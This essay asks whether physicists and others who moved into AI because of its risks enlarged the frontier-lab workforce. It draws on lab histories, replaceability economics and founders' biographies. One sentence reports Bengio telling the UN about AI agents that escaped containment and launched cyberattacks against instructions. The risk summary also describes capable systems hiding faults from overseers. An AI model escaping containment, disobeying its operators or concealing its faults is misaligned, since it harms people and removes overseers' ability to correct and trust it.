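# Scientists and others who changed field to work on AI because of its risks, and whether they enlarged the frontier workforce

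## The question, the labs and the people it concerns

Since the mid-2010s, people trained in theoretical physics, neuroscience, mathematics and philosophy have moved into artificial intelligence, as have people who used to work on global poverty and other charitable causes. Many say they moved because they thought AI might be extremely dangerous and wanted to influence how it turned out. Some joined universities or nonprofits. Others took jobs at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and a few founded such companies.

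The question is whether these people enlarged the workforce that builds advanced AI or took places that others would have filled. A field switch is a move into AI work by someone with training or a career in another discipline or cause. An AI researcher who leaves Google for OpenAI has not switched field, because they already worked in the industry. A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of its time, and the frontier workforce is the technical staff of all such labs, whatever they work on. A safety-branded lab is a frontier lab that says reducing AI risk is a main reason it exists.

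### The argument and how it spread

People who worry about these risks argue that companies are trying to build systems that do most intellectual work as well as people, or better, and that nobody knows how to train such a system to reliably pursue what its makers intend. People can notice and fix the faults of a weak system, but a system more capable than its overseers could hide its faults or do things they cannot stop. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this to chess, where a grandmaster spots a novice's bad moves at once but a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's. Competition adds to the danger, since a company that stops to check its work may lose ground to one that does not. The worst outcomes they fear are human extinction and a permanent loss of human control.

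Each step of the argument has its doubters. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called it "an argument with many steps" in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), and said only that it seemed potentially legitimate. The argument had reached the UN Security Council by September 2026, when Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, told the council about AI agents that had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks contrary to instructions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

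Twenty years earlier hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and most of the people who spread it were not computer scientists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, started out wanting to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, changed his mind, and spent the 2000s explaining why in long essays online. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the case in academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Readers can follow both writers without knowing how to program, because the reasoning is about goals, incentives and what a very capable agent would do. Philosophers and physicists are comfortable with that kind of reasoning, which probably helps to explain who read them.

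The argument gained institutional support from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out, with evidence and arithmetic, how to do the most good with their money or careers. Its early causes were things like malaria nets, but over time a large part of it came to rank AI catastrophe among the most important problems in the world. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit from the movement, spreads concern about AI risk and also tells readers that some safety, policy and security jobs inside frontier labs may be among the most valuable they could take.

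### Three labs and what their founders said

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had been worried about AI since well before then, and in 2011 he called it the "number 1 risk for this century". NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* quoted the remark when Google bought the company in 2014. As part of that deal, Google agreed to set up a safety and ethics board. People who feared AI also helped DeepMind find funding. According to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a gathering for people who expected superhuman machines. There Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who backed them. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, adds that Yudkowsky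 had inspired one of the founders.

DeepMind is still an awkward fit for the label "safety-branded". One founder was deeply worried about AI's risks, but the lab recruited people to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the range of mental tasks people can. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks just to see how people reacted, and that many found the subject "completely bonkers". Safety researchers were scarce. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he recalled that the first one joined around 2013 and would only work on safety part-time because he feared that dropping capabilities work would hurt his career. Legg also said there that DeepMind "always" had a safety group, which is hard to reconcile with a first safety hire about three years after the lab's founding.

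OpenAI followed in December 2015, as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Thiel and others. By Hagey's account, conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress helped lead to its founding. The founding announcement is mostly about sharing benefits widely, but it also mentions how much damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly". In the text reprinted that day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's own site (2015) has only "as possible". Safety soon became more prominent anyway. An early mission page, from when OpenAI had 60 full-time researchers and engineers, describes the lab as finding the path to "safe artificial general intelligence".

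Anthropic began in early 2021, when seven people, many of them with backgrounds in physics, left OpenAI together. They told the Future of Life Institute that they wanted to make a "focused research bet" on both larger models and safety. In an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Amodei attributed the break to two convictions. He believed that models would keep getting much better with more data and more compute (the amount of calculation used in training), and he felt OpenAI's leaders were coming to agree. He also believed that anything so powerful had to be built "in the right way", and he doubted that they were serious about that. Anthropic is the clearest case of a safety-branded lab. By its own account, it exists largely because its founders thought safety researchers needed frontier models to work on, so they would have to build some.

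### Capabilities work and safety work

Capabilities work is research and engineering that aims to make AI models more capable or cheaper to train, such as finding a training method that reaches the same performance with half the compute. Safety work aims to understand AI systems and make them reliable and controllable. It includes interpretability research, in which people try to work out what happens inside a trained model.

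Those two examples are easy to classify, but much real work is not. The standard hard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind that people preferred. RLHF is widely regarded as a safety technique because it makes models do what people want, but it also makes them far more useful, which brings in customers and investment. 80,000 Hours grants in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that RLHF has arguably sped up the whole field. Anthropic acknowledges an ongoing debate over whether RLHF was "really" safety research, and argues that it was, because later safety methods depended on it. Both can be right, which makes it hard to count capabilities researchers.

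Doing safety research on frontier models also blurs the distinction between safety and capabilities work, because somebody has to train the models. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, described capabilities as the "central pillar" of the lab's research, with safety projects organized around it. Her brother Dario compared the large models to a computing cluster, neutral infrastructure on which researchers work out the interesting safety questions. The comparison seems a little generous, because labs compete to train frontier models, and an engineer who gets a huge training run to work for safety's sake has skills that any rival would pay for.

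80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier labs speed up progress towards very powerful AI, including jobs promoting products or courting investors. Within technical work, it guesses that building larger models speeds up progress most, and that fine-tuning or writing applications does so less. A job title is therefore weak evidence of what someone's work did. It is safer to count the whole frontier workforce before asking about the split.

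### When a physicist joins a lab

Suppose a physicist takes a job at a frontier lab because of the arguments about risk. This may add one researcher to the frontier workforce. But if the lab has a set number of places, the physicist may take one that would have gone to a computer science graduate. The physicist might also have gone into AI anyway, for the pay, out of intellectual interest, or because there were no jobs in physics, in which case the risk arguments made no difference to the size of the workforce.

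Choosing between these means making a claim about what would have happened without the risk arguments or the safety-branded labs, which nobody can observe. Effective altruists have argued for years about a version of this problem, which they call "replaceability". The stock example is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Her true effect is smaller than 100 lives saved, because someone else would probably have performed the operations if she had chosen another career. 80,000 Hours made the idea popular and then backtracked. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having sometimes presented the idea too simply. Readers had used the argument to excuse harmful jobs ("someone else would do it") and to dismiss good ones.

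This smaller effect could be anywhere from nothing to nearly the full effect. An employer that loses its first choice may leave the job empty or hire someone much worse. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, points to firms such as the trader Jane Street that hire everyone who is good enough rather than filling quotas, so one more strong applicant pushes nobody out. The effect also depends on where the rejected candidate goes. If our computer science graduate joins a rival frontier lab, the workforce still grows by one, but not if she goes to a bank.

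A hypothetical case illustrates the question. Ines finishes a doctorate in cosmology in 2016, reads *Superintelligence*, and joins a safety-branded lab in 2018 to do interpretability. In 2020 she moves to the team that trains the lab's largest models. She sincerely says that she works in AI because it frightens her.

Ines's motive is real, but it does not tell us what she would have done without it. Perhaps two friends from her doctoral group, who never read Bostrom, were working in machine learning by 2021. If Ines would have followed them, the risk arguments only brought her into AI three years early. That could still matter a lot, because one good researcher adds much more to a lab of 60 people than to one many times that size. But a headcount taken in 2026 would be the same either way.

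Ines's effect on capabilities research also depends on what she did after she joined. She counts as one member of the frontier workforce throughout, but she did almost no capabilities work until 2020 and was a full contributor after that. If she would otherwise have taken a job at Google in 2018 making models more powerful, then reading Bostrom delayed her capabilities work by two years. So it can be true that she joined because of AI risk whether her effect on capabilities research was positive, nil or negative.

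### What hangs on the answer

People who worry about AI disagree over whether organisations that share the worry should build frontier models. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that safety research far behind the frontier may miss the dangers that matter, while safety-motivated research at the frontier may hasten the arrival of dangerous technology. How much the safety-branded labs hasten it depends partly on where their staff came from. If they mostly hired people who would otherwise have been at Google or Meta, their defenders can say that much the same people would have been building much the same systems anyway. If they drew in people who would otherwise have stayed in physics departments, they added to the workforce creating the danger they aim to reduce, and their safety work has more to make up for.

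Legg conceded part of this point when the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, put it to him. He thought DeepMind had accelerated capabilities, "maybe" by a bit, but that much of the progress would have come before long anyway, since good ideas tend to occur to several groups at once. He is not a neutral judge, though he volunteered that he finds the counterfactuals very hard to reason about. Advisers have not settled the question either. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked experts whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities, and it published 11 replies to show the range of opinion. The organisation's own rule of thumb, with exceptions, is to avoid work that mainly speeds up capabilities. It gives little weight to the argument that someone else would do the job, because the lab presumably chose the better candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring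 suggest that labs are short of good people.

In 2026 the same disagreement shifted to whether safety researchers should leave the labs. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes safety researchers who feel stuck because "less conscientious people" will take their place if they stop. Here displacement, the second of the physicist's outcomes, is a reason to stay. A month later Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asked such people to leave, while granting that there are real reasons to stay, such as access to information. Part of his appeal holds even if the labs replace everyone who leaves, because he also wants researchers for LawZero, his own nonprofit, and for others like it. But the departures would slow the labs only if replacements were scarce or less capable.

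Evidence about who joined AI labs does not directly show who should leave them. If a cosmologist chose to stay in cosmology in 2016, a small lab may have had trouble finding someone else. A researcher who resigns in 2026 leaves a famous company that has many applicants, but most of them lack the researcher's years of experience.

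## When an extra entrant raises the total number of researchers

A physicist who joins a frontier lab initially adds one person to the workforce. Having more good candidates lets labs offer slightly lower pay than they otherwise would and so hire more people, but the lower pay also sends some researchers elsewhere. Whether the workforce ends up larger by one person or by a tenth of a person on average depends on which of these effects is stronger.

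### A hundred newcomers

Suppose frontier labs employ 1,000 researchers, and everyone who wants such a job at the going rate has one. Then 100 physicists arrive because they fear AI, and they would work for the going rate or somewhat less. Now 1,100 people want 1,000 jobs, so pay falls until the two numbers match. (In a booming field, pay may simply rise more slowly than it would have.)

Two quantities decide where pay settles. The elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which labs expand hiring when pay falls by 1%. The elasticity of supply, ε, is the percentage of the other researchers who leave, or never come, when pay falls by 1%. If pay falls by p percent, labs want 10ηp more people than before, because 1% of 1,000 is 10. The number of people available has risen by the 100 newcomers, minus the 10εp others who drop out. Setting 10ηp equal to 100 − 10εp gives p = 10/(η + ε), and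 putting that back into 10ηp gives the number of extra jobs. For any number of newcomers s, as long as s is small next to the workforce, the result is:

extra jobs = s × η / (η + ε)

The pass-through, η/(η + ε), is how many more people are employed for each extra entrant once pay and hiring have adjusted.

Suppose labs are eager to expand and researchers are attached to the work (η = 1.5, ε = 0.5). Pay falls by 5%, labs add 75 jobs, and 25 of the original researchers leave. Now suppose the same physicists enter with the same motives, but labs barely respond to pay and researchers can easily get good jobs in finance or ordinary software (η = 0.3, ε = 2). Pay falls by a little over 4%, but labs add only 13 jobs and 87 of the original researchers leave.

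Kuhn used the same ratio in his argument against replaceability, and 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* works through it in more detail. If the two elasticities are equal, each entrant adds half a job. According to the article, the figure is probably below half in banking, where people can easily move to neighbouring industries, and above half in charities, where staff strongly want to stay. AI researchers resemble both groups, since trading firms would readily hire many of them but many would strongly prefer to stay.

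The model can still hold even though no lab cuts its pay because one more person applied. If 1,000 extra applicants would change what labs do, each has on average a thousandth of that effect, although most of them individually change nothing.

A bigger problem is that economists rarely know the elasticities. 80,000 Hours cites two studies of how the supply of nurses to a single hospital responds to pay. One put the elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other at 0.1. With η at 1, those figures imply a pass-through from about 0.2 to 0.9. Good estimates for frontier labs do not seem to exist, and the closest substitute is evidence from other sciences that suddenly gained many researchers.

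### Short of talent or short of compute

A lab with a fixed headcount has η = 0, so the pass-through is zero and every newcomer it hires takes somebody else's place. A lab short of compute is close to this case. If its chips can keep 300 researchers busy, the 301st would spend most of her time waiting to run experiments, so the lab has little reason to hire her even for a lower salary.

A lab that is short of talent but has money, chips and ideas hires everyone good enough at the going wage. In this case η is very large, pay hardly changes, and nearly all 100 newcomers add to the total number of researchers. Dario Amodei's remark that labs bid up talent is consistent with this case.

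A fixed wage can also have the opposite effect. If something keeps pay above the level at which jobs and applicants balance, qualified people already outnumber the jobs, so newcomers don't raise the number employed. 80,000 Hours gives the example of garment factories under a binding minimum wage. A famous lab that pays very well and rejects many capable applicants could be in the same position. The effect of an extra entrant therefore depends more on whether the lab has unfilled jobs or unhired people than on how few frontier labs there are. 80,000 Hours estimates in the same article that an extra entrant adds only slightly more to total employment when a handful of employers dominate a market than under full competition.

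Labs have probably moved between these conditions. Sam Altman recalled that OpenAI was short first of research ideas, then of compute, and for a while of good data, according to *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In 2026 he still considered compute the core constraint. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If Altman's account is right, a physicist with good ideas was harder to replace at OpenAI in 2017 than a similar physicist would be now.

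### The argument over replaceability

In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that taking a job typically had almost no direct effect, which amounts to assuming a pass-through near zero. Kuhn argued for a pass-through close to one, at least at firms that hire everyone above a bar.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, replied in the comments under Kuhn's post that the organisation had never called the net effect zero, and that in an ordinary job market one more willing worker creates between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. But in its 2015 apology, 80,000 Hours admitted that it had sometimes implied the net effect was zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs.

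Another commenter, who signed as Paul, asked how a firm like Jane Street sets its hiring bar. The firm hires anyone who makes it money, but how much a trader can make depends on how many good traders are competing. As more enter, returns fall and firms raise the bar, which offsets part of the newcomer's contribution. Hiring by threshold would then be how supply and demand appears to a firm. This seems right over several years, but Kuhn's version is probably more accurate in the short run, because a lab that can't fill a specialised post may leave it empty for months.

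On the revised view, even a partial effect can matter a great deal. 80,000 Hours pointed out that if a job does a lot of harm and your true share is half of it, you are still doing a lot of harm. It advised people to ask an employer what it would do if it could not hire them.

*replaceability with differing priorities*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that someone who takes a job an equally suitable person would have filled may mostly advance that other person's priorities. If a physicist worried about AI's risks displaces an engineer who simply wants to build powerful AI, the engineer may build it at a start-up instead, but if she displaces another worried physicist, that person may end up at a safety nonprofit.

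### Better recruits and founders

The formula treats all researchers as alike, but labs don't. Suppose a lab has a fixed headcount and 100 newcomers take the places of people two-thirds as productive. Each newcomer does one and a half times the work of the person they replaced, so the lab gains as much output as it would from 50 more of the people it used to hire. This estimate may be too low if some newcomers are exceptional. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

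Founders and fundraisers are another exception to the model, because they create jobs as well as filling them. If s newcomers also bring money for d new posts at the going wage, the same algebra shows that the workforce grows by (sη + dε)/(η + ε). For example, if 10 founders raise enough for 500 posts, the workforce grows by about 436 when η = 0.3 and ε = 2, because many people outside will come for slightly better pay. When η = 1.5 and ε = 0.5, it grows by only about 133, and the rest of the money raises pay and draws staff from other labs. Founders therefore add the most jobs under the same conditions in which an ordinary entrant adds almost none.

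A persuasive founder can expand a payroll before there is much to sell, because labs finance their spending largely from outside investment, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out. Counting those hires as additions to the total number of researchers assumes that the money is new to the field. Investors who backed a safety-branded lab might otherwise have backed a rival.

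### Why twice the staff is not twice the progress

Even a researcher who is wholly extra may not speed things up much. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate at which a lab's algorithms improve as:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the current quality of the algorithms, and φ captures whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find. F is research effort, which the lab produces from research compute K and labour L. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for people duplicating or hindering each other's work. θ is a scaling constant.

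The shape of F depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimises its costs uses σ percent more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and researchers can make up for a shortage of compute by designing better experiments; if it is below 1, they are complements. If σ is zero, the lab needs them in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing without extra compute.

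To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 firm-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which would make people and compute good substitutes.

The paper's other specification replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. It does this because a technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so experiments have to grow with the models. This gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two specifications support opposite conclusions from the same data because raw compute got much cheaper relative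 to wages, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was one-third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with one-third. The baseline estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell to 0.89, which is in the range for complements, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. Both are also co-authors of the later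 Cunningham paper, which describes their findings as inconclusive.

Staff costs offer another way to estimate how much extra researchers add to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab minimises its costs, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by a percentage equal to that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. On that figure, 10% more researchers would raise research effort by roughly 3%.

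σ matters for a larger change. Starting from a one-third share, doubling the staff with compute fixed raises research effort by about 30% if σ is 2.58, the estimate most favourable to people, by 26% if σ is 1, and not at all if σ is zero. Duplication reduces the gain further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at three-quarters in a calculation about the whole economy, which would lower the 30% to 22%.

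Progress also depends on things other than research effort. In the calibrated model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a lab that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% reaches its target after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because the lab has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

The pass-through also depends on σ. Under a standard rule in labour economics, which applies if a lab can buy as much compute as it wants at the going price, η is σ times the non-staff share of costs, plus the elasticity of demand for research itself times the staff share. With a staff share of one-third and an elasticity of demand for research of 1, η is about 2.1 if σ is 2.58 and about 0.3 if σ is zero. If ε is 1, the pass-through is about 0.67 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. So when people and compute are complements, fewer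 of the extra entrants stay, and those who stay achieve less.

### What coding agents change

Whitfill and Wu could assume that AI contributed nothing to research labour before 2025, but that assumption no longer holds. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks both multiples overstate the gain. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work by September. OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday that month, according to Constantin (2026) in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued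 by the man running research*.

AI agents lower the value of joining for someone whose main skill is routine programming, because the lab can rent more of that skill by the hour. But they can make judgment more valuable. If a researcher spends four days a week writing code and one day deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean, agents that take over the coding would let her spend all five days deciding, and steer five times as many projects. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research roughly this way, as many complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. While any such tasks remain, people who do them well are scarce and valuable. Anthropic counts choosing problems and knowing which results to trust among these tasks, though it also reports that Claude is getting better at picking the next step.

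But a researcher who runs five times as many projects needs chips for all of them, and the agents need chips too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham and colleagues). A lab already short of compute may therefore gain less from another good researcher than her increased productivity suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledges that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

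Outsiders can't easily check how these effects balance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For people who switched field between 2015 and 2024, however, the older arithmetic applies to nearly everything they did before 2025.

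### Counting the net addition

The pieces combine into a simple product:

net addition = switchers × causal share × pass-through

Switchers are people who moved from another field into a frontier lab. The causal share is the fraction of them who would not have entered AI, or would have entered much later, without the arguments about risk or the safety-branded labs. With 1,000 switchers, a causal share of 0.4 and a pass-through of 0.5, the net addition is 200 people. All the numbers here are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. A causal share of 0.2 and a pass-through of 0.13 give 26 people, while 0.6 and 0.75 give 450.

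The next adjustment is for role, and it has to cover both the entrants and the people they displaced. In the 200-person example, 400 people entered because of the risk arguments or the labs, and they displaced 200 others. Suppose half of the entrants do capabilities work, but 80% of the people they displaced would have done it.

| | Capabilities work | Safety work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra entrants | 200 | 200 | 400 |
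| People displaced | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Net addition | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The frontier workforce grows by 200 people, but only 40 of them work on capabilities. The 600 switchers who would have come anyway don't contribute to this growth. The risk arguments may have led some of them to work on safety instead of capabilities, though, which would bring the increase in capabilities researchers below 40.

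Differences in productivity can have the opposite effect. If the entrants in capabilities are one and a half times as productive as the people they displaced, the 200 entrants count as 300, and the net addition to capabilities rises from 40 to the equivalent of 140. Founders need a separate entry because the jobs they create depend on how much money they raise and could outnumber everything in the table.

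## How the physics-trained founders and early staff came to AI

One way to estimate the share of people who entered AI because of its risks is to ask them why they entered, and interviewers have repeatedly asked Anthropic's founders. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), during a discussion of the company's preference for physicists, the venture investor Anjney Midha said that four of the seven founders had trained in physics. Three are easy to identify as Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, but the fourth is harder to identify. These three are presumably also the three scientists with doctorates whom the Swiss magazine Bilanz counts in *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026).

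All three had worked in AI for years before they founded Anthropic in 2021, so their reasons for founding it may have little to do with their reasons for entering the field.

### Amodei was in AI before OpenAI existed

The dates of Dario Amodei's career don't fit the simple story of a physicist who went to work on AI because it frightened him.

As a boy, Dario Amodei cared about almost nothing except maths and physics, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*. He told Midha that he studied physics because he wanted to understand the universe, and that AI seemed like science fiction. Near the end of his degree he looked closely at Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, and read Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicted superhuman AI and mostly welcomed it. Amodei concluded that AI had promise, but the methods of the day did not excite him and he did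 not know how to work on it. He chose neuroscience instead, because the brain was the closest thing to an intelligence that he could study.

Dario Amodei began his doctorate in physics at Princeton, and his professors there share their memories of him in The Daily Princetonian's *‘Very sharp, very ambitious’* (2026). The Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 reports in *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的* that a 2007 conversation with the neuroscientist Michael Berry turned him towards biophysics. In Berry's lab he studied how nerve cells in the retina process what an animal sees. The lab had no device that could record enough cells at once, so he built one. He then went to Stanford to work on cancer detection. By the time he reached AI, he had spent about seven years on biological problems, and in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post he called himself "originally a biologist".

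He entered AI at the end of 2014, when he joined Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese search company Baidu. His first project there was speech recognition, which is capabilities work. Within a year he moved to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and in 2016 to OpenAI, a few months after its founding. DeepMind already existed when he switched fields, but he went to Baidu, which was not a safety-branded lab.

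Amodei has given two accounts of why he went into AI. He told Midha that he had long been interested in intelligence but could not act on that interest until neural networks began to work. In the 2026 interview he said that he had wanted to cure disease but began to despair that biology was too complicated for people to understand. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous in 2012, made him think that AI might one day understand it for them. The accounts are compatible, though they put biology and AI in a different order. In neither does he give fear of AI as a reason for entering the field. He also said that he left the university, where he had hoped to become a professor, because AI research needed a lot of compute and companies had most of it.

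Amodei's concern about risk is evident from his time at Google, where he and Chris Olah, later another Anthropic founder, decided to describe some open problems in AI safety in terms that ordinary machine-learning researchers would accept. The result was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation Anthropic recorded between its co-founders, Amodei joked that he had been putting off another project. Either he or Olah (the speaker is hard to identify) also called the paper almost a political project and remembered talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it.

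Amodei was thus already an AI researcher with an interest in safety when he moved to OpenAI from another lab. Without the risk arguments he would very probably still have been in AI, perhaps at Google, so he does not count among the people who entered the field because of its risks. He became important later as a recruiter and founder. Midha recalled that when Amodei called him about starting Anthropic, he offered to find $500,000, then learned that Amodei had meant $500 million.

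### A bored professor and his recruit

Kaplan is closer to the usual picture of a physicist who leaves the field. His mother wrote science fiction, and as a child he wanted to know whether anyone could build a faster-than-light craft. According to 钛媒体, he studied at Stanford and Harvard, worked at the SLAC accelerator laboratory, and became a professor at Johns Hopkins. He moved between particle physics, cosmology and string theory until he felt burned out. Progress was slower than he had hoped, and friends kept telling him that AI was becoming important. In early 2018, after about six years as a professor, he started working part-time on machine learning.

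Kaplan put it more bluntly among his co-founders, saying he had got bored with physics and wanted to hang out with more of his friends. When someone suggested that Amodei had pitched him on the idea, Amodei said he had made no explicit pitch. He had kept showing Kaplan results from AI models, to make the point that the methods were very general, until Kaplan came round.

Danger does not come up in either account. It may still have played some part, because one of the founders who came from physics, probably Kaplan, remembered talking to Amodei about the *Concrete Problems* paper. But Amodei says he showed his friend evidence that AI worked.

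Without the safety-branded labs, Kaplan might well have switched to AI anyway, though perhaps later. Amodei would probably have stayed at Google, where he could have shown Kaplan equally striking results, and Kaplan would have been just as bored. It is unclear, however, whether Google would have had much use for a part-time physics professor. If Kaplan did come because of OpenAI, he probably took nobody's place at first, because a professor trying out a new subject for part of the week is not competing with a computer science graduate for a vacancy.

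McCandlish did his doctorate at Stanford on quantum gravity. He joined OpenAI in 2018, and Kaplan said he helped recruit McCandlish. None of these accounts makes McCandlish's reasons clear. He entered AI through a safety-branded lab and might not have entered the field without it. But he was also a young theorist whose friends were leaving for machine learning, and that might have been enough to draw him into AI anyway.

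The best-known early work by Kaplan and McCandlish is the paper on scaling laws that they published with Amodei and others in January 2020. Tom Henighan, another physicist, co-wrote it, so he had entered AI by 2019. One of the founders recalled that the scaling work was done in the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team believed that forecasts of AI progress would help people take safety seriously. It also wanted larger models because the existing ones were too weak to benefit much from training on human feedback. A headcount by team would therefore have counted these physicists as safety staff, although their findings showed every lab what it could gain from building bigger models.

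The founders' concern about risk is much better documented as a reason for leaving OpenAI than as a reason for entering AI. In Stanford eCorner's *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI* (2024), Daniela Amodei described the seven who left as mostly OpenAI's technical safety and policy leadership. When they left, Kaplan had been doing machine learning for almost three years, and Dario Amodei for six.

### How friends carried the recruitment

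The recruits came through personal connections. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had been Daniela Amodei's boss at the payments company Stripe. When he was starting OpenAI, she told him that her brother Dario was the smartest person she knew and that Brockman would be lucky to get him. Dario Amodei brought in Kaplan, who helped bring in McCandlish.

Most of the links were much older than OpenAI. Olah met Dario Amodei and Kaplan on his first visit to the San Francisco Bay Area, when he was 19 and they were postdocs, and he later sat next to Amodei at Google Brain. In the Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) introduced, Daniela Amodei said that McCandlish and Tom Brown, an engineer who became another founder, had been roommates. She also said that Kaplan and McCandlish had worked together at Stanford during their doctorates, but Kaplan did his at Harvard, so he was probably at Stanford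 as a postdoc or a visitor. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that many of the founders had worked together in the physics community.

Friends mattered partly because the public evidence was confusing. In the mid-2010s, predicting very powerful AI was not respectable in machine learning. One founder, probably Kaplan, had the impression that AI researchers were psychologically damaged by the "AI winter", the years when funders gave up on the field after earlier promises had failed. He thought physicists were arrogant enough to keep talking about grand schemes. An outsider who asked the average AI professor whether to switch might have heard that there was no hurry, but Kaplan could ask a friend he had known for years, who had left science himself and could show him the latest results.

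These friendships also helped the lab judge candidates. A specialist in quantum gravity has no record in machine learning, and an ordinary recruiter would struggle to tell a brilliant one from a good one. Kaplan could judge McCandlish's ability because they had worked together. Recruiting through friends can draw people from physics departments who would never have answered an advertisement, and whom a lab without physicists might never have considered.

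Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish were linked by a chain of friendship, so their careers are weaker evidence about the causal share than those of three physicists who had never met. If Brockman had not hired Amodei, Kaplan might have gone to Google or stayed at Johns Hopkins, and McCandlish's choice would probably have changed too.

The founder with the plainest safety motive was not a physicist. He is evidently Brown, though the transcript does not name the speaker. In 2016 he had experience of start-ups and wanted to help with AI safety, but he did not think he was good enough at maths. Some of the people he consulted told him that he would need to be superb at decision theory, and others doubted that powerful AI was coming at all. He wavered for about six months, with another start-up among the alternatives, until OpenAI replied that he could help with safety by doing engineering. Both the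 safety argument and the lab seem to have made a difference to his decision, and he says so without prompting. None of the three physicists has given a similar account.

### Physicists who came without the risk arguments

Physicists were moving into neural networks long before anyone founded a lab to make AI safe. John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, brought ideas about energy and stable states into the field in 1982. His student Terry Sejnowski started out in general relativity and switched to neuroscience after sitting in on a course. So some physicists would have moved into AI in the 2010s even without Bostrom's writing on its risks.

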